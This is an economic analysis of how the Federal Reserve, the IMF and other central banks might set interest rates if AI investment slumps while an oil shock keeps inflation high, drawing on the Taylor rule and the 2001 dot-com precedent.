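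In the example, a central bank that considers the demand slump and the loss of capacity equally likely could set its rate halfway between 4.6% and 5.5%, at about 5%. That would be too high for a demand slump and too low for a loss of capacity, but by less than half a point in either case. Alternatively, the bank might hold at 5.5% for a few months if it expects better data soon, or cut faster if it fears a wave of defaults. Publishing the scenarios would help investors distinguish a change in the data from a change in the bank's priorities, though the bank still wouldn't know which scenario it was in.

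### What falling share prices do before the central bank acts

Falling share prices tighten financial conditions even if the central bank does nothing. The BIS noted that credit spreads also tend to widen at such times, especially for companies with weak credit ratings. Both restrain the economy, as higher rates would, so a central bank that had planned to raise rates by half a point might raise them by a quarter instead.

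Under the Taylor rule, a drop in spending by shareholders lowers the policy rate only slightly. McKay estimates that a 20% fall in US share prices would reduce consumption by 0.2% to 0.5% of GDP. The rule halves that figure, so the policy rate would fall by only 0.1 to 0.25 percentage points. The fall in share prices on 5 November was far smaller than 20%, so on its own it gave the Federal Reserve little reason to change its plans. A collapse in lending would be a much stronger reason.

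Central bankers also have to avoid counting the same loss twice. The IMF's 1.8% loss of US output already includes the effects of falling share prices. A forecaster who puts the 1.8% into the rule and then subtracts more for the fall in share prices will get a rate that is too low. A move from shares into bonds, like the one on 5 November, further complicates the calculation by offsetting part of the tightening.

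Higher interest rates can themselves cause the slump. The BIS warned that the increases needed to contain inflation could set off a sharp fall in asset prices after a long period of heavy risk-taking. A central bank that raises its rate to 5.5%, as the rule prescribes, might find six months later that the right rate is 4.6%, partly because of its own increases. Raising rates in small steps reduces this danger but also gives inflation more time to become entrenched.

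### Cutting too early or too late

If the AI slump turned out to be mild, a rate cut in early 2027 would add to demand in 2028, just as US core inflation was supposed to be settling at its target.

The larger risk of easing too early is that workers and firms come to expect high inflation. A central bank that loses people's trust later has to restrain the economy more to bring inflation down by the same amount. The BIS report makes this point about supply shocks and adds that people still remember the inflation that followed the pandemic. It also offers some reassurance, since inflation expectations were lower and labour markets less tight than after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

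Waiting too long does damage that is harder to undo. The BIS describes many of the contractors that design and build data centres as financially weak and vulnerable if the hyperscalers cut back. If such a firm goes bankrupt and its staff leave, a lower interest rate a year later does not bring it back. Workers who stay unemployed for long also lose skills and contacts. A slump in demand can therefore reduce the economy's capacity if the central bank neglects it.

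A central bank can reverse a quarter-point cut at its next meeting, which is a reason for a small early cut when the signs of a slump are strong. The argument is weaker when inflation has been above target for years, because quickly reversing a cut may convince people that the bank is not serious about lowering inflation. For a bank still raising rates, pausing is usually the least harmful response to early signs of trouble. A pause does little damage if the slump does not come, and the bank can start cutting if it does.

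Some economists oppose easing monetary policy after share prices fall because they think it encourages investors to take more risk. Suppose investors see a one-in-five chance that AI shares will fall by 50%. Their expected loss from a crash is 10%. If they believe the central bank will cut rates and limit the fall to 25%, the expected loss drops to 5%, so they will pay more for the shares and borrow more to buy them. Prices rise further above what the companies' profits justify, and the eventual crash can do more damage. Traders called this belief the "Greenspan put", after Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, and the put option, a contract that lets an investor sell at a guaranteed price.

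The objection is strong when a central bank cuts rates because shares have fallen, but weaker when it cuts because it expects high unemployment and low inflation. In that case, refusing to cut would also hurt people who never owned AI shares. One test is whether the bank would have made the same cut if output had fallen just as much for another reason, such as a collapse in exports. Share prices affect the Taylor rule's result only through output, inflation and r*.

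Central banks can also deal with a financial panic without lowering the policy rate. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve offered emergency loans to other banks and still raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point. Emergency lending works when sound institutions are short of cash, but it does little when firms no longer want to invest. Before a panic, regulators can limit how much banks lend to a single group of borrowers and require banks to hold more capital. In October Georgieva wrote that such tools could contain the build-up of risk. By December she was asking whether they were strong and broad enough for the speed and scale of AI.

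### The IMF's advice during 2026

In January, before the war in the Middle East, the IMF said that if the technology boom continued, it could raise the neutral interest rate, as the dot-com boom had, and central banks would have to tighten policy. If investors lost faith and demand dropped quickly, the IMF called for "a speedy reduction in policy rates".

Both halves of this advice fit the Taylor rule. If the boom raises r* from 1% to 1.5% and the output gap from +0.5% to +1%, the policy rate rises from 5.5% to 6.25%. In January, the IMF had in mind the table's plain demand slump, with or without a lower r*, and had little reason to add an oil shock. According to the BIS, inflation was at or approaching target in most countries before the war, with the United States and China among the exceptions.

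The war changed the emphasis of the IMF's advice. In July it urged policymakers to preserve price stability and did not repeat its January advice about cutting interest rates quickly in a slump.

On 20 September Georgieva went further, saying that inflation was stubborn, that the IMF expected no quick resolution and that "many central banks have to tighten", according to IANS's *IMF chief says world economy faces multiple risks despite resilience* (2026). At the same event she warned that disappointment over AI could be a shock to the system. Kurtenbach's *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*, for AP, reports that she repeated her advice on rates in Singapore on 7 October, saying that countries should raise borrowing costs as needed to control inflation while protecting their most vulnerable people.

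Her article of 15 October was less specific. She wrote that central banks must "stay on their toes" because AI would affect inflation differently from country to country. This is good advice but hard to act on. The central banks of South Korea, where AI orders have lifted exports, and of an oil importer with no technology industry could both follow it while moving rates in opposite directions.

The IMF did not reverse itself between January and November. Its January call for fast cuts was about a possible slump, and it called for higher rates in September because inflation had already risen. But Georgieva's remark on 6 November was more cautious than the January advice. She asked central banks to take a slowdown into account without saying what the result would be. With inflation well above target and oil above $100 a barrel in October, a drop in AI investment could coincide with rising prices,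 which would make a fast cut much harder to defend. The public advice also does not specify how large a slump would have to be to outweigh a given rise in inflation.

### The dot-com precedent

The last time an American technology boom ended, the Federal Reserve cut rates very quickly. According to the IMF's *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025), the Fed had raised its policy rate by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000 to contain inflation. That brought the rate to 6.5%, and by December 2001 the Fed had cut it to 1.75%.

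The Nasdaq Composite peaked in March 2000. The Federal Reserve raised its rate by another half a point two months later and did not start cutting until January 2001, about ten months after the peak. The US economy was in recession from March to November 2001, and unemployment rose from 3.9% in December 2000 to 5.7% a year later. Fast cuts did not prevent the recession, though it was mild and might have been worse without them. The terrorist attacks of 11 September also affected the outcome. The policy rate was 3.5% before them, and more than a third of the total reduction came afterwards.

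Low inflation made these cuts much easier. The Federal Reserve's preferred measure of core inflation was a little under 2% at the end of 2000, compared with 3.3% in July 2026. Oil also got cheaper during 2001, while the war kept it expensive in 2026.

Under the Taylor rule, a 1.8% slump in output lowers the policy rate by 0.9 percentage points, but whether the new rate stimulates the economy depends on inflation. With r* at 1%, an initial output gap of +0.5% and inflation at 1.8%, the slump lowers the rate from 2.95% to 2.05%. That is 0.25% after inflation, well below r*, so it stimulates the economy. With inflation at 3.5%, the rate falls from 5.5% to 4.6%, which is 1.1% after inflation and still slightly above r*, so it provides no stimulus.

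The Federal Reserve cut interest rates by 4.75 percentage points in 2001. Under the Taylor rule, the output gap alone would have justified a cut that large only if output had fallen by 9.5% relative to capacity, far more than it did. The Fed started from a high rate and was trying to prevent a deeper recession, so its response is a poor guide to how much it would need to cut rates in an AI slump of the size the IMF describes.

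Taylor later argued that the Federal Reserve had kept rates too low for too long after the dot-com bust and had helped inflate the housing boom that ended in the 2008 financial crisis. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during that crisis, replied in 2010 that rates had been close to what the Taylor rule prescribed if it used forecast inflation instead of current inflation. Their disagreement would matter again in an AI slump during an oil shock, because current inflation could then be much higher than forecast inflation.

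The BIS looked further back, at the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s and the enthusiasm for electrification in the late 1920s, as well as the dot-com years. Each time, a real technological advance attracted more investment than its returns justified, and a recession followed when that investment fell. Four episodes in two centuries are limited evidence, particularly since people tend to remember the booms that ended badly. The BIS also found that harmful supply shocks have been more frequent than falls in demand since the pandemic, which reverses the earlier pattern. Central bankers therefore have less reason than in 2001 to assume that weak output will bring inflation down.

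The Federal Reserve's ability to cut interest rates as quickly as it did in 2001 could depend on when an AI slump began. If the Strait of Hormuz reopens in March 2027, as the IMF assumes, and conditions broadly return to their prewar state by that October, US core inflation would be near 2% at the start of a slump in 2028. The Federal Reserve could then cut quickly without much risk to prices. It would have much less room to cut if the slump began in early 2027, with the strait still closed.

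## What central banks and governments have said and done

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates shortly before AI shares fell on 5 November. In September it raised its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, its first increase since 2023, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). On 28 October its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee, voted 10–2 to keep the rate at 3.75% to 4%, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). US consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September.

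The committee came close to raising the rate again in October and described the decision in its minutes as "a close call" (Rogers, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*, 2026). Warsh explained the decision to the press, saying that inflation had been above the 2% target for nearly six years and that energy prices had risen again in recent weeks (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). The committee wanted more information before acting. Credit had tightened for some businesses and households since September, but Warsh would not call financial conditions tight.

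The real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate supports that reluctance. The policy rate was about 3.9% and consumer price inflation was 3.7%, so the real rate was about 0.2%, or about 0.6% using July's core inflation of 3.3%. Fed officials have put the neutral real rate at around 1% in recent years, so the policy rate was probably still stimulating the economy slightly. Warsh implied this in September when he described the increase as removing "a dose of accommodation", according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). The Fed had previously called its policy "modestly restrictive".

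In the Fed's September projections, 12 officials expected one more quarter-point increase in 2026 and four expected half a point. After the October hold, only the December meeting remained, so the 12 would be right only if the Fed raised the rate then. The median forecast had no cuts in 2027, which suggests that most officials were not counting on an AI slump, though they often change these projections.

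### Warsh's supply-shock argument

Georgieva moderated a conversation with Warsh in Bangkok on 16 October. He said central bankers had to treat AI as a shock, because companies' spending on it raises demand before the technology adds to supply, according to ThaiPublica's *IMF ชวน “เควิน วอร์ช” ไขโจทย์ AI เปลี่ยนโลก* (2026). He expected productivity and potential growth to rise in the medium term. Ifeng reported that he saw AI in the long run as a positive supply shock that could expand the economy's capacity without necessarily raising inflation.

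If capacity keeps pace with demand, firms do not run short of workers or equipment, and the central bank has less reason to slow spending. In earlier speeches, Warsh had said AI could let the economy grow without worsening inflation, which could allow the Fed to lower interest rates, according to Rugaber's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026).

The opinion column *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) called Warsh's theory a long-run bet at a time when AI was clearly adding to inflation. If the Fed kept rates low in 2026 because it expected cheaper production in 2030, it would add to demand for several years before the extra capacity arrived. Warsh has not proposed this. He defended the September rate increase, and in Bangkok he linked the surge in AI investment to pressure on prices.

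Even if AI eventually lowers inflation, interest rates may not fall. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said on 13 November that permanently faster productivity growth could make firms want to invest more, raising their demand for funds. That would push up interest rates. In the Taylor rule, a half-point fall in inflation lowers the policy rate by 0.75 points, and a 0.75-point rise in the neutral rate would cancel that. Warsh's premise can therefore be right without leading to the cheaper borrowing he has associated with it.

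He has been open about how much he does not know. In an August speech at the annual Jackson Hole conference, published by the Federal Reserve, he asked how much of the gain from AI would go to AI developers, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud companies, and how much would eventually reach other businesses and consumers. He also asked how the price of tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and that developers charge for, would change. The price of using older models might fall almost to the cost of running them, while customers paid more and more for the best ones.

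If tokens were very cheap, firms that use AI could more easily cut their own prices. But AI developers' profits would also fall, which could cause the slump that the IMF fears.

### Fed officials who worry about prices and debt

The committee disagreed about AI from Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June. According to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026), one group of officials saw continuing price pressure from the AI buildout, while another was more confident that falling energy prices would reduce inflation. Energy prices then rose again, which weakened the second group's case.

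By November, several officials were openly blaming AI for inflation. Rugaber reported that they were concerned about the AI buildout's demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Figures released the same week showed that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

Raising the policy rate may do little to reduce AI investment. A company that hopes to earn 15% a year on a data centre is unlikely to cancel it because borrowing costs a quarter of a percentage point more, though a family buying a house might change its plans. The Fed can still lower overall inflation this way, but much of the slowdown then falls on industries that did not cause the extra demand, such as housebuilding, which was already shrinking.

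Other concerns are about how companies pay for the buildout. Yields on US government bonds with maturities of two to ten years rose by about 0.35 percentage points between the Fed's July and September meetings, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Market commentators gave several reasons, including heavy private borrowing for AI, which competed with government borrowing for investors' money. Hyperscalers were still paying wide spreads on their AI debt, partly because they were issuing so much of it.

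If AI companies borrowed less in an orderly slowdown, credit would become cheaper for everyone else, so the Fed might need to cut rates somewhat less to support the economy.

Federal Reserve officials warned at their October meeting that rapid growth in AI debt and opaque financing were raising risks to financial stability, according to ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026). They also said AI investment was fuelling inflation. Both concerns would support some restraint while the boom lasts, but they could conflict once it ends, because cheaper credit would help indebted AI companies survive while inflation might still require higher interest rates.

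The September minutes also contain some evidence that AI shares were not simply overpriced. The Fed's markets manager attributed the whole rise in US share prices in 2026 to strong actual and expected earnings. Prices had fallen relative to earnings. But a share that looks cheap on this year's earnings forecast can prove expensive if AI customers spend less than analysts assumed.

### Where Warsh and Georgieva agree and differ

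Warsh and Georgieva both expect AI spending to raise demand first and productivity later, and both want inflation brought under control in the meantime. Warsh said in Bangkok that the path was likely to be "a very bumpy one", and Georgieva said on the same day that some turbulence was hard to avoid.

Warsh and Georgieva differ more on how large the gains will be. Speaking in San Francisco on 16 November, Warsh said AI could speed up innovation so much that growth stayed "substantially higher than the long-run average". In October, Georgieva estimated that AI would add half a percentage point a year to world growth over a decade, and she thought current expectations were too high. Half a point a year would be a large gain by historical standards, so both could be right if Warsh was describing a hopeful case and not a forecast.

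Georgieva has also been more direct than Warsh about interest rates. At the Bangkok meetings she urged central banks to keep policy restrictive where inflation persisted, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). Warsh refused to say what he might do at coming meetings and credited the economy's durability to broadening business investment, according to Almazora's *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (2026). The difference in tone partly reflects their jobs, since a hint from a Fed chair can move markets within minutes, while Georgieva sets no country's interest rate.

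Warsh did not mention inflation in his San Francisco speech, and Rugaber contrasted the omission with the worries of Warsh's colleagues. Warsh had said in Bangkok a month earlier that AI was raising prices, so the omission does not imply that he denies it.

### The US Treasury's reply to the IMF

US Treasury officials rejected the IMF's October assessment as too pessimistic, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*IMF警告AI投资泡沫风险 呼吁全球合作稳增长*, 2026). They pointed to record US share prices, strong output and an improving Japanese economy. They argued that American policies on tax, trade, energy and deregulation were creating the conditions for more investment, higher productivity and lasting growth, and that AI and other American innovations could be a positive shock for the economy.

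Strong output is the best of these reasons. The government later put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, well above the 2.3% the IMF expected for all of 2026. This suggests that the IMF may have been too cautious about the near future, although one good quarter doesn't disprove a forecast for the year, particularly after slower growth in the first half.

Record share prices are a much weaker reason to doubt the IMF's slump scenario. The scenario starts with a fall in share prices, and prices usually reach a high shortly before they fall. The Nasdaq set a record in October, only weeks before the November fall. That fall does not prove the IMF right either, since its scenario also includes a drop in AI investment.

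A strong economy in October is also weak evidence about the risk of a slump by 2028. The Treasury's claims about tax and deregulation are more relevant, because the United States would be less exposed to a cutback in AI spending if those policies encourage investment in many industries. In October, Warsh also saw investment broadening beyond high technology, though Furman's figures show that private investment outside AI-related categories had shrunk as a share of GDP since 2023–24.

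South Korean shares had their largest weekly fall in 18 years and Japanese shares lost 5.4% in the week of the Bangkok meetings, despite the Treasury's optimism. CFi.CN attributed the swings in emerging markets to expectations of higher US interest rates and uncertainty about the AI investment cycle. A strong American economy could still cause trouble abroad, because strong domestic demand gives the Fed more reason to raise rates.

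### Central banks outside the United States

In October, Warsh described "a synchronous tightening in monetary policy" around the world and said he was surprised by how well economies were holding up, according to Taipei Times' *Warsh optimistic about US resilience* (2026). The dollar had weakened over the summer, partly because the gap between US and foreign interest rates had narrowed, according to the Fed's September minutes.

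The economist Maurice Obstfeld warned in 2022 that central banks raising rates at the same time could slow the world economy more than any of them intended if each ignored the effect of the others' increases. When the ECB raises rates, for example, Europeans buy fewer imports, which reduces demand in Asia and the United States. An AI slump would add to the slowdown, because companies would be cancelling orders while earlier rate rises were still taking effect.

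Philip Lane of the ECB argued that a higher neutral rate left room for one more rate increase. Jefferson's reasoning about the United States was similar, though Lane was considering much lower interest rates. If a loss of confidence in AI reduced the neutral rate again, the same argument would support a pause.

Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, was more concerned about jobs. He said the transition to AI could be disruptive, Ifeng reported. On a panel with Georgieva on 16 October, he compared AI to the opening of world trade, which created great wealth, but many people lost their livelihoods when manufacturers moved production to cheaper countries. According to Kurtenbach's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026), he expected AI to be beneficial overall but to leave some people worse off, and warned that there would be a backlash if society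 did not help them.

Interest rates are a poor way to help workers displaced by AI. Suppose AI replaces 100,000 office workers while hospitals cannot find enough nurses. A rate cut may create more vacancies, but the office workers would still lack the training to fill them, and the cut may push up nurses' pay and hospital prices. Governments are mostly responsible for retraining and income support. A central bank still has to work out how much of any rise in unemployment comes from weak demand, because it can reduce that part.

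### An AI exporter and a country without AI industry

South Korea imports nearly all its oil, which left it exposed to the war in the Middle East, but its export boom has paid for much of the more expensive energy. Japan's exports were also up in September, by about a fifth from a year earlier. Ifeng reported that countries benefiting from the AI boom had coped better with the energy crisis than others, although booming exports hid weak consumer spending and other economic weaknesses in Asia.

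Strong exports make it safer for the Bank of Korea to raise rates against inflation, but they also make an AI slump particularly hard to handle. Chip sales would fall, and foreign investors might sell Korean shares and the won. A weaker won would raise the local price of oil even if its dollar price did not change, so the central bank could face falling output and more expensive imports at the same time. A fast rate cut would support spending but could weaken the currency further.

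A country such as Kenya, which imports its fuel and sells almost no AI hardware, has no AI boom to offset expensive oil. Its central bank might have to keep rates high to protect the currency while the economy is already weak. Low-income countries' demand for the IMF's low-interest loans had risen sharply by October, according to CFi.CN.

An AI slump could lead the central bank to cut or raise its policy rate. It might be able to cut if the world economy slowed enough to make oil cheaper, which would ease inflation. It might have to raise the rate if frightened investors demanded higher interest from poor countries. Georgieva's advice to take a slowdown into account also applies to this country, although it has no AI investment of its own to lose.

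Brazil is a different case because it exports crude oil but few chips. After five quarter-point cuts, its central bank kept its policy rate at 13.75% in early November because inflation risks persisted, EconoTimes reported.

### After the November fall

The Fed had no scheduled rate decision in the month after 5 November, so it could not cite the fall in one. The minutes it published on 18 November covered the meeting that ended on 28 October. The officials who came close to raising rates at that meeting had already seen some volatility, and Warsh said then that they "were not surprised" by it, but the much steeper fall came later.

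The Bank of England's November decision was due at noon in London on the 5th, before trading opened in New York. The ECB, the Bank of Japan and the Bank of Canada had scheduled their next decisions for December, so the Bank of Korea, which was due to meet in late November, was the first of these banks that could take the fall into account.

Fed officials' speeches are better evidence of how they reacted to the drop in share prices. Official data on 10 November showed that inflation had accelerated in October, and many members of the committee then signalled support for further rate increases, including one in December. They did so within about a week of the drop. They may have considered it and judged it too small to matter, which would be consistent with what Georgieva asked for, but they gave no sign that it had made them want lower rates.

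Warsh came closest to Georgieva's point in his San Francisco speech, ten days after hers. He described three possible paths for the economy. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reports that he called them illustrative, not forecasts. In the worst path, investors stop expecting such high returns and share prices fall, which slows the economy and raises unemployment. US technology shares were falling again on the day he spoke. He said Fed staff had begun to evaluate different scenarios for AI.

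The table shows the three paths. Warsh did not comment on the Fed's next steps, so the last column is inferred from how interest rates work.

| Path | Growth | Employment | What it could mean for the policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared gains | Persistently above its long-run average | Close to full employment | Lower inflation favours a lower rate, but strong investment favours a higher one |
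| Job displacement | Above its long-run average | Unemployment too high for full employment | A cut helps only if demand is also weak |
| Disappointed investors | Slowdown | A more notable rise in unemployment | A cut, or a smaller increase, if inflation allows it |

Warsh's speech shows that the Fed was preparing for an AI slowdown, but not that it had changed its forecast or policy because of one. The Fed calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, in such speeches because an executive order from President Trump requires federal agencies to use the term. Warsh's example of falling returns after heavy investment applied to the data centres that companies were already building, although the term may suggest a distant technology.

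Investors had reasons both to raise and to lower their interest-rate forecasts after 5 November. Falling share prices made weaker spending more likely, which favoured lower rates. The inflation figures and officials' comments the following week favoured another increase. Investors bought bonds on 5 November, but this does not show that they expected lower rates, because people also buy bonds for safety.

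On 16 October investors put the chance that the Fed would leave rates unchanged at its next meeting at about 86%, up from 55% two days earlier, according to the FedWatch measure cited by ABC News. FedWatch derives these odds from the prices of contracts that pay out according to the Fed's policy rate. If the only alternative was a quarter-point increase, the average increase investors expected fell from 0.11 to 0.035 percentage points over those two days, so the large swing in the odds reflected only a small change in the expected rate. The Fed did leave rates unchanged, but the committee's decision was close.
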